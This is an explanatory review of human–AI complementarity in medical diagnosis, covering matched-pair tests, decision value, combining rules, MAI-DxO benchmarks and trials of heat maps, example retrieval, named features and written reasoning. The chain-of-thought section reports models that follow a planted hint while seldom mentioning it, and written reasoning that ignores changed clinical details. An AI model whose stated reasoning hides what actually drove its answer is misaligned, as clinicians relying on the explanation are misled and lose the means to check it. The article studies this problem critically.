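| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On these figures a hospital might be tempted to let the score decide. The test asks instead whether physicians can tell apart patients who look identical to the score:

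1. Pair up patients who match on all nine characteristics.
2. For each pair, toss a coin and, if it lands heads, swap the physicians' two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the physicians used nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, the swaps should help about as often as they hurt. Most swaps change nothing, because the physicians admitted both patients or both had the same outcome. Of 1,000 perfectly matched pairs, only 44 were informative. In 42 of them, the physicians had admitted the patient who needed admission and sent the other home, and in 2 they had done the reverse. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 1,000 tries.

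This is strong evidence that the physicians' decisions reflected information the score lacked, though part of the result could come from how Alur and colleagues defined the outcome. Admission makes an urgent procedure more likely. A patient who goes home and stops bleeding without treatment counts as correctly discharged, even if a specialist would have treated the same bleed in the hospital. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is reduced because a different doctor usually decides on the procedure and the records show which patients came back, but they acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

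A positive result also leaves open whether a better algorithm could replace the expert. For example, the Glasgow-Blatchford score ignores blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A physician can ask about them, but a better algorithm could include them whenever they are in the record. The result shows only that no algorithm limited to the score's nine inputs could capture everything the physician adds.

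Matching works badly for X-rays because no two are identical. Alur and colleagues note that an evaluator can instead match only on an algorithm's prediction. A hospital could then pair patients its software gave the same risk and check whether the radiologists' readings still distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

### Information that never changes the decision

An expert's extra knowledge may improve a prediction without changing the decision. Suppose that missing a cancer is five times as bad as ordering an unnecessary CT scan. Ordering the scan then makes sense whenever the chance of cancer is above one in six, or about 17%. The software estimates the chance at 60%, and the radiologist's opinion lowers the estimate to 30%. The radiologist has improved the estimate, perhaps by a lot, but the patient gets the scan either way. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would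 be 50%, and the patient would not get the scan once the radiologist's opinion was included.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) turns this into a measure called *boundary regret*. It is the difference in expected payoff, after hearing the expert, between the best action and the one the algorithm had already recommended, averaged over everything the expert might say. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that this average equals the value of asking the expert. An opinion that never moves a case across the threshold therefore has no value, however much it improves the estimate.

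They tried the measure on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five findings, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and finding. When missed disease and false alarms counted equally, the readings that most improved a classifier's probabilities also tended to improve decisions. The correlation averaged 0.48 and was positive in all 25 combinations. When missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, the correlation was close to zero (−0.05). When a false alarm counted five times as much as missed disease, the readings had no estimated decision value in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of X-rays on which radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the radiologist's reading had no such value in 97% of cases.

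Shah and colleagues took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the right answer, so a radiologist who saw something most of the others had missed got no credit for it. The exact figures therefore deserve less weight than how the results changed when the same readings were scored with different penalties for each kind of error. A hospital that sends its radiologists the cases where they disagree most with the software could be wasting their time. It should first decide how bad each kind of error is, then look for cases near the resulting threshold.

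### Why no fixed rule can do the combining

Even if both parties have something to add, a simple formula, such as averaging their probabilities or following whoever is more confident, may not extract it. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no does worse than the *less* accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The theorem assumes that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of all the patients to whom one of them gives a 90% chance of disease, 90% have it.

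An invented set of 60 patients shows how this can happen:

| Patients | Expert's probability of disease | Software's probability of disease | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | all have the disease |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | none has it |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | none has it |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 4 have it, 1 does not |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. If each answers yes above 50% and no below, each is right on 51 patients. Following the more confident party, or averaging the two estimates, gives the right answer on only 46, because the more confident party is wrong whenever the two disagree. Calibration describes how reliable a 90% estimate is over all patients, which can be very different from how reliable it is when the other party gives 40%.

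The theorem concerns the worst case, so averaging may still work well for a particular tool. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining succeeds. One is that the errors are independent, which nobody can guarantee between a doctor and software. The other is a record of how the two have performed together. In the invented example, anyone who had studied past cases would know to answer no whenever the two disagreed, and would be right on 56 of the 60. If one party is never wrong when completely sure, it is also always safe to follow that party on those cases. This supports letting the software normally decide and having the expert overrule it only for an obvious mistake, much as Meehl's observer overrules the formula on seeing the broken leg.

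Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a pairing can work. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model cases as falling into types. They assume that, for each type, the pair's error lies somewhere between the expert's and the algorithm's. If the algorithm is at least as good on every type, the pair can't beat it. Complementarity requires each party to be better at something, and it becomes easier as those differences grow. Two of their examples give the expert's judgment the same weight, 25% on type A and 75% on type B, and differ only in how unevenly the two parties perform (lower numbers are better):

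| | Expert | Algorithm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller differences** | | | |
| Type A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Type B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Larger differences** | | | |
| Type A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Only the pair with larger differences achieves complementarity, although the averages for expert and algorithm are identical. But type B patients in that pair would have been better off with the expert alone, at 0.35 instead of 0.46. Donahue and colleagues find that complementarity in their model makes at least one group worse off in this way. An expert who always picked the better party for each type would avoid this, though they doubt that real people can. If type B patients are mostly of one sex or ethnicity, the better average comes from treating that group worse, so an evaluator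 should break down the three accuracies by patient group.

### When the software is far ahead

In much of the research above, expert and algorithm are fairly close. Recent diagnostic systems have opened much larger gaps. On October 22, 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, asking for information, ordering tests and revising their diagnosis. The company announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), are these:

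| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), much of the system's strength came from the underlying models, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best.

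These comparisons test the system against physicians working without it, so they don't measure how well the two would do together, but they do allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 0.17 × 0.64, or 11%, of the very hard cases. A physician who always chose correctly between their own diagnosis and the system's would therefore reach 89%, six points above the system alone. That gain would disappear if the physician corrected every system error they could but also overruled about 7% of its correct answers. For the emergency cases, the same calculation also gives a ceiling of about 89%. Both ceilings would be lower if the physician and the system tended to make errors on the same cases. Diagnosis is open-ended, though, so a physician discussing a case with the system might reach an answer that neither had proposed.

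The physicians in the study were generalists working individually. In practice, specialists or whole teams would handle the very hard cases, and they might have considerably more to add. In an earlier version of the test, from 2025, MAI-DxO scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that this version denied the physicians textbooks and colleagues and left out the complexity of real practice. The *Science* study partly addresses this objection by allowing references, which raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind.

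The objection about real practice is harder to answer with simulated cases. Doctors write up a published case after they have examined the patient, and usually after they know the diagnosis and which details mattered. Someone had to notice the swollen joint or get the patient to admit to heavy drinking before the system could request that fact. Generalists seem to have little to add once those facts are on paper, but they may add a lot at the bedside, where they know things that nobody has written down yet. They also have to find out which treatments the patient would accept, which diagnostic accuracy scores don't measure.

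The software's lead also appears in tests on real patient records, which are less artificial than puzzles from a journal. In April 2026, *Science* published a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that included actual emergency department cases. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In one case, it used a history of lupus in the records to identify what was wrong with a patient. The model still depended on clinicians to write the records.

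Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly and physicians will evaluate the same patients independently. If the researchers publish the results case by case, readers will be able to see how often the system and the physician fail on the same real patient, which the simulated comparisons don't show.

### A reliable process without complementarity

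A hospital using software this strong could fail the test of complementarity and still make excellent decisions. If the software were never wrong, no doctor working with it could beat it, yet a doctor who accepted all its answers would be following a reliable procedure. Ferrario and colleagues use this example in their January 2026 paper to argue that complementarity is not necessary for reliability. It is not sufficient either, because an untrained user may improve on good software for a while by luck or in easy conditions.

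Their alternative comes from reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gets things right. They want to assess the whole arrangement of a particular task, particular software and qualified people using it under a fixed procedure. They ask when someone outside the arrangement, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in accepting its output. A record of complementarity counts in the arrangement's favor because it shows that the people or the software alone would have done worse. It counts for more if the gain is large, lasts through software updates and doesn't wear out the staff. Other evidence includes validation on the right kinds of patients, training for users and someone responsible for monitoring errors.

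This account explains why the same result can deserve different weight in different hospitals, but it has no formula for weighing one kind of evidence against another. If a radiologist working with the software scores two points below the software alone, but monitoring is superb, a manager can't use the account to decide whether to keep the radiologist involved. It is more useful for handling updates. The track record applies to a particular combination of software, people and procedure, so a hospital that installs a new version can't assume that the old record still applies. It needs to check again whether the errors of its experts and the software overlap, and how often its experts overrule right answers.

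## Choosing an explanation for images: heat maps, similar cases and named features

Once a hospital has checked that its radiologists and software can correct each other's errors, it has to decide what to show alongside the software's advice. For images, designers mostly use heat maps, similar past cases, or named features (signs a specialist would look for, such as a ragged border). How the software produces each type of explanation determines which errors that explanation can expose.

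### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Most software for medical images is a neural network whose early layers detect simple patterns, such as edges, and whose later layers combine them into more complex ones. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is a common way to get a heat map out of such a network. For the suspicious spot on the chest X-ray, it would work like this:

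1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the output of the last pattern-detecting layer. This is a stack of coarse grids, often 7 cells by 7, and each grid records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image.
2. For every cell in every grid, calculate the gradient of the cancer score, which is how much the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each grid. The result is a weight for that pattern, positive if the pattern raises the cancer score and negative if it lowers it.
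4. Multiply each grid by its weight and add all the grids together, cell by cell.
5. Set any negative totals to zero, stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray and color it.

In symbols, A(k, c) is the strength of pattern k in cell c, and y is the cancer score:

w(k) = average over all cells c of ∂y / ∂A(k, c)

heat(c) = max( 0, Σ over k of w(k) × A(k, c) )

The addition in step 4 discards most of what a radiologist would want to know. Suppose the network had only two patterns, ragged edges with a weight of 0.5 and calcium, which is typical of an old scar, with a weight of −0.4. In the cell over the spot, ragged edges have a strength of 4 and calcium a strength of 3, so the heat is (0.5 × 4) − (0.4 × 3) = 0.8. The radiologist sees a warm patch over the spot but can't see that the network also detected calcium, the best evidence that the spot is a scar.

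The map is also less precise than it looks. On an X-ray 35 centimeters wide, each of the seven columns covers 5 centimeters, which is wider than the spot. Other methods calculate the gradient for every pixel and give finer maps, but these are often noisy and can change a lot after small changes to the image, according to the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues at Oxford cite evidence in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that many such methods produce maps that don't depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

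A heat map can reveal that software relied on a metal marker or a ruler, but it shows only which areas of the image the software used, not how it used them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can mislead dermatologists. A heat map highlights the lower left of a mole, and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there and assumes that the software based its diagnosis on it. The software may have used something else in the same area, and the dermatologist has no way to find out.

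### Similar cases

To find similar cases, the software uses the network to turn every image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Images that the network processes in similar ways get similar lists. The software then looks for the past images whose lists are closest to the new one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used cosine distance, which for two lists a and b is

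distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

In one study, each photograph of a patient's skin appeared with three training images: the two most similar with the same skin tone and the most similar with a different one. All three had the diagnosis the software had predicted, so they could never be evidence against it. A search that ignored the diagnosis would be more informative. For example, a radiologist would have good reason to doubt a cancer warning if four of the five most similar X-rays showed old scars. Even then, the network's measure of similarity may depend on something irrelevant, such as the exposure of the film.

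*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a display of four X-rays in which physicians have confirmed the disease that the software suggests. The reader decides whether the new X-ray looks like them, without any explanation of the model. This comparison can reveal when the software has misclassified a spot as well as when it has picked the wrong one, provided that a person can tell the suggested disease from the actual condition by eye.

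Nicolson and colleagues used a network that calculates its output by matching parts of an ultrasound image to stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and adding up the weighted matches. Displaying four prototypes was enough to cover 80% of the network's reasoning on average. Like MYCIN's printed rules, these explanations describe what the program actually computed, though a clinician may see no resemblance between the parts it matched.

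### Named features

Dermatologists distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole using an established list of visual features. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained a network on magnified skin images, some of which dermatologists had annotated with those features. The software displays its diagnosis, names the feature it is most confident about and marks its location. Dermatologists can detect an error if they check the marked area and don't find the feature, which they could rarely do with a heat map alone.

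Such a system can only name features on its list, so it cannot explain a diagnosis that depends on anything else. In the strictest designs, the network bases the diagnosis only on the named features. The 2025 network instead has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so it could correctly name a feature that had little influence on the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues chose this design because it let them train on unannotated images as well, which made the diagnoses more accurate. The need for annotation also helps explain why the approach is rare. In their earlier paper, Chanda and colleagues noted that a 2022 review of 29 studies on explaining skin-cancer software found only two with models built to be understandable from the start.

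### A test with a biased model

In a randomized vignette study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built bad models to test whether heat maps help clinicians catch a model's errors.

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states assessed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two vignettes without advice, was 73.0%. Six other vignettes came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions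 alone (231 people) or with heat maps (226).

| Model | Change from baseline, predictions alone | Change from baseline, with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (95% CI 0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2). Given that interval, heat maps might have reversed more than half of the drop in performance caused by the biased model, or made it slightly worse. Even with heat maps, clinicians did about nine points worse than they had with no software, so a hospital can't count on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model.

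Based on these figures, the software's average benefit with predictions alone would disappear once roughly 20% of patients got biased advice, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. The difference between these limits is as uncertain as the 2.3 points, but both are low enough to matter, because a model can easily be biased against a group that makes up a third of a hospital's patients.

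A smaller study of a different task also found little benefit from heat maps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Yet the same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for understandability and trust.

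In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour called for better tools to show clinicians why a model makes specific decisions. Several teams have since compared heat maps with other displays or tried alternatives.

### Four displays for the public and for doctors

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One showed the prediction with a confidence score, and each of the others added either a Grad-CAM map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. Everyone judged each image both with and without the software. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The following figures are from the December 2025 preprint.

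In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The software was right on 10 of the 12. Its advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, with these changes for each display:

| Shown with the prediction | All images | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
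| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

On average, every explanation beat the bare prediction, but each also did more harm than the bare prediction when the advice was wrong. In every row, the loss from wrong advice was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain from right advice. The displays therefore differed mainly in how strongly they swayed people, and hardly at all in how well they helped people tell good advice from bad. Written explanations had the best average because the software was right five times in six. If it had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, written explanations would have done worst, lowering accuracy by almost four points, compared with about three for each of the others.

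In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named a skin disease from a photograph, which is much harder than choosing between two options. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without advice and about 33% with it. The confidence score alone brought the largest gain, 25.8 points, and written explanations the smallest, 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only a prediction. This is true of the averages, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

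Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, arguing that physicians check an explanation against their medical knowledge, while laypeople use it to form an opinion. That may be part of the reason, but the physicians were initially right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. They also often failed to rank the software's correct diagnosis first, even though the software was right in about 79% of cases. About 60% did have the right disease in their top three.

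To separate expertise from task difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential," meaning they were right only on images the software also got right. This measure partly reflects skill, because a student who ignored the software but missed the hardest images would also count as deferential.

Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. Their agreement was 0.42 on correctness and 0.37 on informativeness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If specialists disagree this much about which explanations are good, a busy clinician will struggle to recognize bad advice by its explanation.

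### Explanations that the reader can check

Named features have the most encouraging result among specialists. In the 2025 melanoma study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin images, half of them melanomas, first with the software's plain prediction and later with its named features as well. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant difference (p = 0.013) but less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

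The study's design makes it hard to attribute all of that gain to the explanations. The dermatologists saw the same images twice and always saw the plain predictions first, so some of them may have improved through practice. Chanda and colleagues point to research suggesting that physicians remember few of the medical images they have seen, but a group that saw plain predictions both times would have shown whether practice helped. The dermatologists may also have followed the software more often when it gave explanations. In the 753 decisions in the eye-tracking analysis, they disagreed with it 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The software alone had scored 86.5% on the larger set of images from which the researchers drew the study's 48, so following it more often would probably have raised the dermatologists' scores.

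In the earlier melanoma study, named features increased the confidence and trust of the 116 clinicians, but the rise in their accuracy was not significant. The software in that study displayed every feature it detected, including uncertain ones, while the 2025 version displayed only the most certain one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the longer list may have confused people. But the later software was also more accurate, and participants had fewer other questions to answer, so the shorter list may not explain the better result.

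Two-factor retrieval, which shows four confirmed examples, did best in Solomon and colleagues' own comparison, but its lead was too small to be conclusive. They had 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. The software was wrong on a third of the X-rays.

| Display | Accuracy when the software was right | Accuracy when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 45% | 24% |
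| Prediction only | 64% | 27% |
| Prediction and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Prediction and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues describe about 70% as the highest "overall" accuracy, but that figure covers only the X-rays the software got right. Weighting the two columns by how often the software was right gives roughly 55% with examples, 52% with either of the other kinds of advice and 38% with none, all below the software's own 67%. The effect of the software being right or wrong did not differ significantly between displays. Examples did no better than the prediction alone in the right-hand column, which covers the X-rays the software got wrong and is where the benefit should appear if examples helped physicians recognize wrong advice. The physicians also did badly on those X-rays without advice, so the images may have been too hard for examples to help.

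The Oxford study shows that individuals can react very differently to the same display. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetrics trainee to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this alone, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and its prototypes, waiting at least a day between stages. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the prototypes, though the second improvement was not significant. The model's average error on its own was 9.4 days.

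Six of the ten participants did better with the prototypes than with the estimate alone and four did worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One participant found that the highlighted regions "often bore no relationship to the test image." Another lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions. Those who later called the explanations helpful had generally improved, but nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their age and clinical experience, predicted who would. A hospital couldn't use this result to decide which staff should see prototypes, though it could let people try them and compare their errors with and without them. The task was unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head and look up the gestational age on a chart. They might have found it easier to check an explanation based on those measurements.

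### Why some studies find a benefit

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found one of the larger benefits, in a study where the advice was never wrong. They gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, labeled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the relevant area. A senior radiologist drew the arrows and wrote the advice, so the study tested an ideal explanation rather than one produced by software. The 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians were 5.7 points more accurate with arrows, a significant difference (p = 0.042). The 106 radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate, which was not significant (p = 0.12). The radiologists were already close to a perfect score, and these two results don't establish that arrows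 help non-specialists more.

All the advice in this study was correct, so a physician who accepted it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The benefit of the arrows was therefore an increase in agreement with the advice, which could have come from a better understanding of the X-ray or from greater trust in the advice. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that physicians in their earlier study, which used the same cases, often failed to dismiss wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit after showing only correct advice.

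Across these studies, how often the advice was wrong does a lot to explain the results:

| Study and readers | Explanation | Advice wrong | Effect of adding the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, non-specialist physicians | arrows | never | +5.7 points, significant |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists | named features | about 14% (estimated from the software's test results) | +2.8 points, significant |
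| Xu and colleagues, lay people | similar images | 17% | +2.3 points when the advice was right, −2.4 when wrong |
| Solomon and colleagues, physicians | four examples | 33% | +5 points when the advice was right, 0 when wrong, no significant difference between displays |
| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians | heat maps | biased model in half of the advised vignettes | +1.5 points with the standard model, +2.3 with the biased one (not significant) |

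The two significant gains come from the studies in which the advice was wrong least often, where simply following the advice more would raise accuracy. None of the five studies found a significant improvement in how well people rejected wrong advice.

Explanations probably also help more when the reader can check them. In a 2023 survey, which Solomon and colleagues cite, Fok and Weld found that explanations seldom led to complementarity unless they helped people verify the answer. Named features and confirmed examples give the reader something to compare with the image, and they seem to do a little better than heat maps, but the studies differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence. A proper comparison would randomly assign specialists to heat maps, examples or named features from the same software, and include enough wrong advice to measure how often each group catches it.

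The results on expertise are easier to reconcile when correct and wrong advice are considered separately. In Gaube and colleagues' study, non-specialists benefited when arrows accompanied correct advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, explanations helped lay participants when the advice was correct but hurt them more when it was wrong. Both results would follow if people who know less about the task tend to accept advice that looks well supported. The results for specialists are less clear. The 2025 melanoma study found no link between years of experience and benefit from explanations. The earlier melanoma study found that dermatologists who used skin magnification more regularly benefited more, which suggests that familiarity with the features may matter more than seniority.

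A hospital choosing a display now could sensibly start with a prediction and a confidence score, and add an explanation only if it outperforms that display both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Named features are worth trying first where specialists already agree on what to look for and someone has annotated enough images. Confirmed examples are easier to set up because they need only a library of diagnosed cases. Heat maps could still expose software that relies on irrelevant cues such as a marker or a ruler, but Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations were ineffective at revealing such cues.

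## Choosing a written explanation: reasoning from language models

A language model can explain its advice in sentences. For the spot on the chest X-ray, it might write that the border is ragged, that the patient has smoked for thirty years, and that both make cancer more likely than a scar. This gives the radiologist reasons, while a heat map gives only a location. But a heat map comes from a calculation on the network's internal values. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and this process doesn't ensure that the explanation describes how the model reached its diagnosis.

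Two common formats are *chain-of-thought* and *differential diagnosis*. Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, either because the user asks for it or because developers trained the model to do so. A differential diagnosis lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. Doctors made such lists long before AI, partly to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

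### Reasons the model may not have used

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the factors that mattered to the output and correctly describes how they led to it. It can leave out most of the computation, but it has to meet four conditions:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters. If the model would still answer "cancer" after writing that the border is smooth, the border was not a reason.
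- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the steps. The model did not settle on it first and then look for arguments.
- **Completeness:** the steps include every important cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow accepted standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

Researchers can test for some of this by planting a hint. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, the question included a suggested answer, such as "the answer is C." Models usually chose that answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a hospital, the hint could be a referral letter that says "probable cancer." If the model adopts the letter's diagnosis but writes only about the ragged border, the radiologist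 will mistake the referring doctor's opinion for an independent one.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem. Training models to reason also seems to help. In another study they cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training.

Medical questions give similar results, at least with small models. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions to see whether the reasoning changed too. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic," for example, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across all edits to severity, negation and the patient's age or sex, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same 72.9% of the time.

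Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Some edits may not have needed a mention, such as a changed age in a question where age is irrelevant. But the models did no worse when the researchers corrupted the written reasoning or didn't ask for any, which suggests that it contributed little. The 72.9% comes from 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than what a hospital would buy today. The researchers could not read the reasoning of the three commercial models they tested.

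A high accuracy score doesn't show that a model's explanations are faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct clinical answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. This could be because a model has little need for the written steps when it can produce the answer without them. It could also explain why chain-of-thought is more likely to be faithful on harder problems. Barez and colleagues describe research suggesting that models need the written steps to solve those.

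An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Suppose a model recognizes a disease because it saw similar cases in training, but justifies the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. A doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient and may find that it doesn't fit. But the doctor can't tell from the argument whether the model copied the referral letter or relied on some other shortcut. Researchers often overlook this limit. Fourteen of the 35 medical papers that Barez and colleagues classified based their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's computation.

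### Radiologists with three kinds of written advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors decide better with written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

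The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without AI, 24 to see a short answer, 30 to see a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and 23 to see step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 wrote all the advice, and the researchers left its errors in.

| Advice | GPT-4 alone | Gain over radiologists without AI (95% CI) | Radiologists agreed with right advice | Radiologists agreed with wrong advice |
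|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first diagnosis), 80% (any of the five) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was right or wrong. For the ranked list, agreement means agreement with the first diagnosis.)

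Step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7.2 points (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital where several of them work, added in a press release that short answers and lists without elaboration can lead to misplaced confidence.

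The last column of the table supports this for the list but not for the short answer. Radiologists agreed with wrong advice about equally often whether they saw a short answer or step-by-step reasoning, but those who saw the reasoning agreed more often with correct advice. The figures also don't measure over-reliance directly, because the radiologists recorded no diagnosis before seeing the advice. Some of those who agreed with a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone.

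The list's poor result is harder to explain. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. They cite 1970s research in which people failed to notice what was missing from diagrams of possible faults. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. Many radiologists seem to have taken the top entry as the recommendation, even in these cases.

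The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to explain step by step, 15 when asked only for a diagnosis and 13 when asked for a list (counting only the first entry). One case is 5% of the test, so if 90% of radiologists accept a correct answer, one more correct answer can raise a group's score by up to 4.5 points. That would be more than half of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage over the short-answer group.

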